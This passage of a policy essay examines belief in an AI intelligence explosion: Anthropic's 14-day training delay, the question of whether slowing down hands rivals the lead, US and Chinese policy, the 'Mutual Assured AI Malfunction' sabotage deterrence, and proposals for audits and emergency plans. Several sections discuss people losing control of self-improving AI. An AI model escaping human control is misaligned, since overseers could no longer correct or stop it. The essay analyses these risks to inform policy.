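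The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much more scathing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver lost in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. He calculates that if people lose control of AI after six more generations of models, a 14-day delay for each generation would add up to 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

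His conclusion depends on how likely he thinks disaster is. Someone who believes, as Amodei does, that the right choices can make the risk very small has less reason to stop. But even on that more hopeful view, 14 days is too short for the work Amodei wants to do, and he describes the wait as only a small first step.

### Would slowing down hand rivals the lead?

The opposite objection is that a developer that slows down gives its lead to somebody less careful. Anthropic uses this argument when it refuses to make unconditional promises. Häggström wants the company to stop unilaterally. He notes that Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has argued against this, while Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have criticised Alexander's argument.

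Amodei calls his six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports his estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, or about 15% of a nine-month lead over a Chinese one.

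However, if Lifland is right that the delay sets progress back only a few days, Anthropic can't lose much of its research lead. The company might still lose customers by launching its next model six weeks late, but that wouldn't give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. A slowdown long enough to satisfy Häggström would help competitors much more, unless they slowed down too.

Competitors can't simply agree to do that, because competition law restricts agreements that reduce output or delay products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, but Altman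 said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Even if the lawsuit fails, it may make executives more cautious about discussing a joint slowdown.

### Is the explosion a sales pitch?

Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about runaway progress to raise money. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, and points out that METR's report of a doubled pace appeared shortly before Anthropic's initial public offering, for which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The offering raised $81 billion. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to ABC News, though one day's trading doesn't show why investors bought.

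Anthropic's handling of METR's evidence doesn't fit the charge very well. A company that wanted to impress investors would have had good reason to publish the higher estimate of its speed-up, but Anthropic published the lower one and removed most of the supporting evidence. However, Anthropic also had other reasons to be cautious, since a figure of two would have raised the question of whether it had crossed its own threshold, and the details could have helped its competitors.

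Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list everything that might go wrong in such documents, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or hype. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Investors therefore heard much more about self-improvement as a business plan than as a threat. This supports the charge of hype about rapid progress, but not the idea that Anthropic used talk of catastrophe to sell its shares.

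Anthropic made real but limited sacrifices. It accepted later releases, moved staff off capabilities research and let outsiders examine its work. But it kept doing research, kept the right to redact what METR publishes, and can end the 14-day experiment at any time. In August it decided not to release a model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one, but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

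Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had when it filed. The company would find a long pause very hard to afford, because it would have to keep paying for chips while it had no new models to sell.

### What would profit explain by itself?

The profit motive is enough to explain much of this behaviour. A company that sells coding agents would use them to automate its own work even if it expected AI progress to level off next year. It would also keep its best algorithms secret. To avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, it might hold back a model that criminals could misuse. It might also support regulation that smaller competitors would struggle to comply with, and Amodei mentions that critics have accused him of this.

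Profit is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's promise to help a rival, which the company made before it had a major product to sell. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a waiting period before using new models in its own research. Customers would hardly notice this rule, which makes sense only if the danger comes from AI speeding up AI development, and Anthropic could have gotten good publicity from something easier to understand. But a 14-day wait is a small sacrifice, so the rule is better evidence of which danger Anthropic's leaders have in mind than of how much they would give up to avoid it.

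The belief also gives developers reasons to go faster. Amodei's argument for staying at the frontier and his fear of authoritarian states both depend on AI being powerful enough that it matters who builds it. In a statement on the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Anthropic said that democracies had to keep the lead, and predicted AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027. Profit and the belief therefore both give the company reason to compete, but only the belief gives it much reason to slow down.

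Anthropic's present conduct can't show which motive is stronger. A sincere believer caught in a race would take easy precautions alone and make burdensome ones depend on its competitors, but so would a company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much. The motive would become clearer if Anthropic pulled well ahead with a highly capable model, because it has promised to delay in that situation until it can show that it has contained the risk. Shareholders could do little to make it break that promise, since Mowshowitz reports that the founders will largely keep control through a special class of share. The founders would have to decide whether to keep the promise and risk losing a very valuable lead.

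## What has the belief led governments to do?

Governments usually cite the economy or the military as their reason for acting on AI, and rarely an expected intelligence explosion. Officials may have other reasons in private, so the most useful evidence comes from decisions that make sense if they expect an intelligence explosion but not if their motives are economic or military, or the reverse.

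### Keeping chips from China

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials said China was using such chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. They did not mention an intelligence explosion. The restrictions came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Belief in a threshold became influential afterwards. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, American policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first permanent dominance. On this view, the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from getting there first. An essay from the newsletter High Capacity, reposted by Personal Learnings, calls this "race to the bomb" logic and says it later became a key rationale for the controls.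 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write more cautiously in The Wire China that the goal of an AGI lead reportedly motivated the Biden administration, in part, to expand the controls and to issue its "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could import.

Chip controls matter far more to someone who expects an intelligence explosion. Suppose they put China a year behind instead of six months. In the earlier example with an *r* of 1.25, the American lead in algorithmic efficiency would be about 35-fold instead of 8-fold by the time American algorithms had improved a thousandfold. With an *r* of 0.8, it would be 1.3-fold instead of 1.15-fold. But a government that only wanted to keep AI out of Chinese weapons would restrict the same chips, so we can't tell from the controls which reason mattered more.

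Donald Trump's administration scrapped the diffusion rule in May 2025. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. This deal makes sense if the government wants income and customers for American technology, but not if it expects the first superintelligence to rule the world.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

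The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closest to treating AGI as a prize that only one country can win. Its first recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for the project when supplies were scarce. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is roughly what Chalmers calls AI+. It did not mention recursive self-improvement in the recommendation, so it may have expected AGI itself to be decisive, with or without an intelligence explosion.

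The comparison with the atomic bomb has also served more ordinary aims. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up science with government data and supercomputers, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

### The Trump administration's race

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Its main measures included speeding up permits for data centres and exporting complete packages of American AI to allies. A country can win such a race by having more customers and power stations, even if its rival builds the most capable model.

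A month later David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, rejected the idea of a rapid takeoff. He argued that believers had expected one model to improve itself and pull far ahead of the others, whereas the leading models were close in ability. That was fair evidence that no intelligence explosion had begun, but little evidence of what would happen once AI could do most of the research, which no model could do in August 2025. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

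Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that he has also said the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China. Amodei says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and agrees with him.

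Bauschard asks what such a lead would consist of, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, and a lead held in September might be gone by October. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* argues that winning the AI race guarantees no benefit unless the winner has a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI would turn into profit or military success. People who believe in a threshold have such a theory, because they expect AI that improves itself fast enough to put its owner ahead in everything else. Officials who reject the threshold need a different theory, and the one in the Action Plan is based on market share.

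In 2026 the administration became involved in the release of new models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

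This framework would be a poor defence against an intelligence explosion. A developer can use a new model for AI research for months before releasing it, or never release it. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. A check before release would miss those systems. The framework is better suited to the more familiar risk that customers or foreign governments will misuse a powerful product. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders couldn't check its reasoning.

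### Do China's leaders want superintelligence?

Specialists on Chinese policy disagree about this, partly because they are reading the same documents differently.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that AGI is now part of China's plans for modernisation. It cites a meeting at the industry ministry in June 2025 and the State Council's "AI+" plan that August, which tied the most advanced models to industrial upgrading and set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. According to the paper, Beijing is mobilising state institutions, elite laboratories and companies to achieve breakthroughs, so that it controls its own AGI, and to spread the use of AI, so that people at home see the benefits. It expects progress on each aim to help the other.

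Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese industrial policy, gave a different account to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but he said Chinese policymakers and most of the industry care more about making models efficient, getting people to adopt them and putting AI into physical machines. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* makes the same case in the same words, and Chan also writes High Capacity, so the three sources give one expert's view. The American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

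The AI+ plan's targets support Chan's view. The plan calls for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but sets no date for building AGI. The Chinese phrase translated as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, so its use in a plan, including the five-year plan of March 2026, does not prove that officials want a machine that surpasses people at everything.

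China's behaviour over chips also suggests that it was not in a desperate race to superintelligence. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials were urging companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, which Washington had just agreed to let them buy. A government in such a race would probably have taken every chip on offer. Beijing seems to have cared more about building its own chip industry, although a government that expected a long race might make the same choice.

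At a Washington event that AEI describes, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead in AI hadn't destabilised relations with China more. He would expect Xi Jinping to find even a tenuous lead almost intolerable if Xi believed what American developers say about their technology. The simplest explanation is that Xi does not expect the lead to become decisive. But he might also expect China to catch up, or see no good way to stop the Americans.

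China's shortage of computing power is the hardest evidence to interpret. Chan considers it one cause of China's different approach, and a country that cannot win a race to build the largest models has good reason to compete at something else, whatever its leaders believe. A writer in American Affairs thinks China's emphasis on wide use could be a sincere bet rather than a fallback. Telling which is true would require seeing what China did with plenty of chips. If it then gathered them into one secret project, the Jamestown Foundation's reading would look much stronger. For now, there is good evidence that China's leaders want advanced AI, but only weak evidence that they are racing for a decisive advantage.

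### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI. They think China would see it coming and would not sit still. They expect states to deter one another instead, and reason as follows:

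1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals lose either way.
2. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop such a project before it succeeds.
3. They also have the means. They can spy on the project, covertly sabotage its training runs, launch open cyberattacks and, in the last resort, bomb its data centres.
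4. Every state can work this out, so each expects rivals to wreck any attempt at a monopoly.
5. No state therefore has much to gain from making the attempt.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want states to agree in advance which steps would follow which provocations, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake. They also want states to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and the United States to make more of its own chips so that it depends less on Taiwan.

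The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest at the second step. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, and a missile launch is unmistakable. Sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, so it works only if other states notice in time that a project is nearing the threshold.

A foreign spy agency would struggle to tell whether a loop of AI self-improvement was accelerating or dying out, because the two can look much alike in the first year. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and its estimates are still consistent with either. Satellites can count data centres, but they can't show how good the algorithms inside have become. If the acceleration were real, waiting for certainty would also be dangerous, because with an *r* of 1.25, efficiency goes from a thousandfold gain to a millionfold gain in less than nine months.

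Acting on early signs is risky too, because they can be false alarms. Suppose one rival project in ten is heading for an intelligence explosion, and a warning sign appears in 90% of those projects but also in 20% of the ordinary ones. Only a third of the projects showing the sign would be dangerous. A state that struck every time it saw the sign would attack two harmless projects for each dangerous one, and it would risk war each time.

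Supporters can answer that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. A government that is unsure what will provoke an attack may stay well away from anything that could. Spies might also learn more from researchers' messages than from satellite pictures. But vagueness deters only leaders who believe that their rivals take superintelligence seriously, and the evidence on China gives American leaders reason to doubt that China does. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. This objection implies that much of the danger lies in the ambiguous period.

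AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tries to address the problem by making projects easier to see. In this scenario, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's AI chips. Publishing everything would make a sprint much harder to hide, but it would also give many more people access to dangerous knowledge. Countries would also have to agree on all this before deterrence could work as intended.

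### The white paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than a dozen other researchers raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion directly with governments, in a paper by Chan and colleagues, whose estimates of *r* came up earlier. The group included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The researchers wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

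The paper's most striking evidence is Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. These figures measure automation, and the argument that automation would then accelerate progress depends on the uncertain estimates of *r*. If the pace rose tenfold, a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

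Chan and colleagues fear that changes could come faster than society can adapt, that people could lose control of AI, and that a modest lead could become decisive. They warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke a war. They also expect large benefits, including earlier medical cures. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, because scarce computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent many of their scenarios.

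Their first request is for auditors to work inside the leading companies and for the companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research budgets, and whether AI makes important research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues would need much of the same information to work out whether the loop can sustain itself.

Chan and colleagues also want governments to be able to slow an intelligence explosion. Governments could set safety requirements, limit how fast capabilities grow, and prepare to shut down risky experiments. They could also require developers to do AI research on networks with no connection to the internet. Chan and colleagues suggest international agreements to pace progress if necessary, with tools for checking compliance developed beforehand. They also ask states to make clear how deterrence would apply during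 an explosion. This would help reduce the danger of unexpected escalation, but it wouldn't make the start of an explosion easier to detect.

Other proposals would prepare society for the effects. They include emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, unemployment and loss of control, and ways for citizens and branches of government to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

The argument for moving early does not require an explosion to be likely, because governments that wait may have no time to prepare if one happens, while those that prepare unnecessarily lose only what they spent. This is a persuasive case for auditors and emergency plans, which are fairly cheap. It is less persuasive for a strict speed limit, which would delay useful medicines and products every year it was in force, so governments would want stronger evidence before imposing one.

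### What the United States and China have agreed

Three days before the white paper appeared, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name does not mean that either government expects superintelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, in which the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

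Trump and Xi, who had met in Washington, also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two countries planned to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis. Ordinary military rivalry is enough to explain both arrangements, since each country would want to know, for instance, whether the other had ordered a cyberattack or had lost control of the AI that carried it out.

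The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that promise. The phrase about human control could refer equally well to a runaway superintelligence or to a drone that chooses its own targets. Neither government is known to have promised to limit automated AI research.

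### Wider declarations

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year is fast for diplomacy, but if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, AI could replace the best human researchers before the framework exists.

Smaller groups can move sooner, but they leave out the countries that matter most. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

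Krasodomski (2026), in the Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI*, suggests that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control of AI. He adds that this would need the support of both the United States and China. Every international proposal for restraining an intelligence explosion faces the same difficulty, since a limit that didn't bind the leading countries would leave them free to start one.

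### Which measures make sense even without an explosion?

Governments don't have to settle the forecast before they do anything. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends a strategy that it calls "Freedom of Action", which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises. RAND identifies five things that nobody knows:

- how close dangerous AI is
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
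- whether states can cooperate to restrain development
- whether one state can gain a decisive advantage
- whether states can suppress rival AI programmes

Different answers favour different strategies, from American dominance to a worldwide halt. RAND would therefore spend money now on keeping several of these strategies possible. Clark compares current American policy to spending everything on a faster car and nothing on seatbelts or brakes. He co-founded Anthropic and is not a neutral judge, but RAND's reasoning does not depend on his opinion.

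The table applies the same reasoning to some of the measures that governments have considered.

| Measure | If no explosion comes | If one does |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting how much AI research AI does | Better forecasts of jobs and growth | Early warning |
| Protecting AI models from theft | Fewer losses to spies and criminals | Fewer people able to start an explosion |
| A US–China channel for incidents | Less danger that a cyberattack leads to war | A way to talk when there is little time |
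| Tools for checking an agreement | A modest research cost | A pause that rivals can trust |
| A crash programme to build AGI | Great expense and a frightened rival | A faster race with less time for safety |
| A long halt to AI development | Years of lost benefits | Time to make AI safe |

The first four measures are worth having whether or not the forecast is right. The crash programme looks bad in both cases, unless its supporters are right that the winner could stay safe and in control. The value of a long halt depends almost entirely on whether the forecast is right.

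Measurement has the broadest support. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that most existing data come from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over. Benchmarks also don't show whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Almost all the researchers Field interviewed favoured transparency measures, but they were split on whether regulators should set "red lines" that AI must not cross. In his newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball advises policymakers to keep "the hysterics to a minimum". He also favours targeted policy, whether automation merely speeds up familiar progress or changes the field completely.

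Who receives the information matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, bitter rivals who learn each other's abilities can take more risks, and if governments deter each other by threatening sabotage, news that a company has passed the threshold might invite an attack. Companies could report the details confidentially to a regulator and publish only broad totals. But a foreign government would have little reason to trust another country's regulator, so an international agreement would need an independent way to check the figures. Engineers would have to design and test methods for this well before anyone needed them, since a government that suspects its rival of starting an intelligence explosion may have only months to find out.
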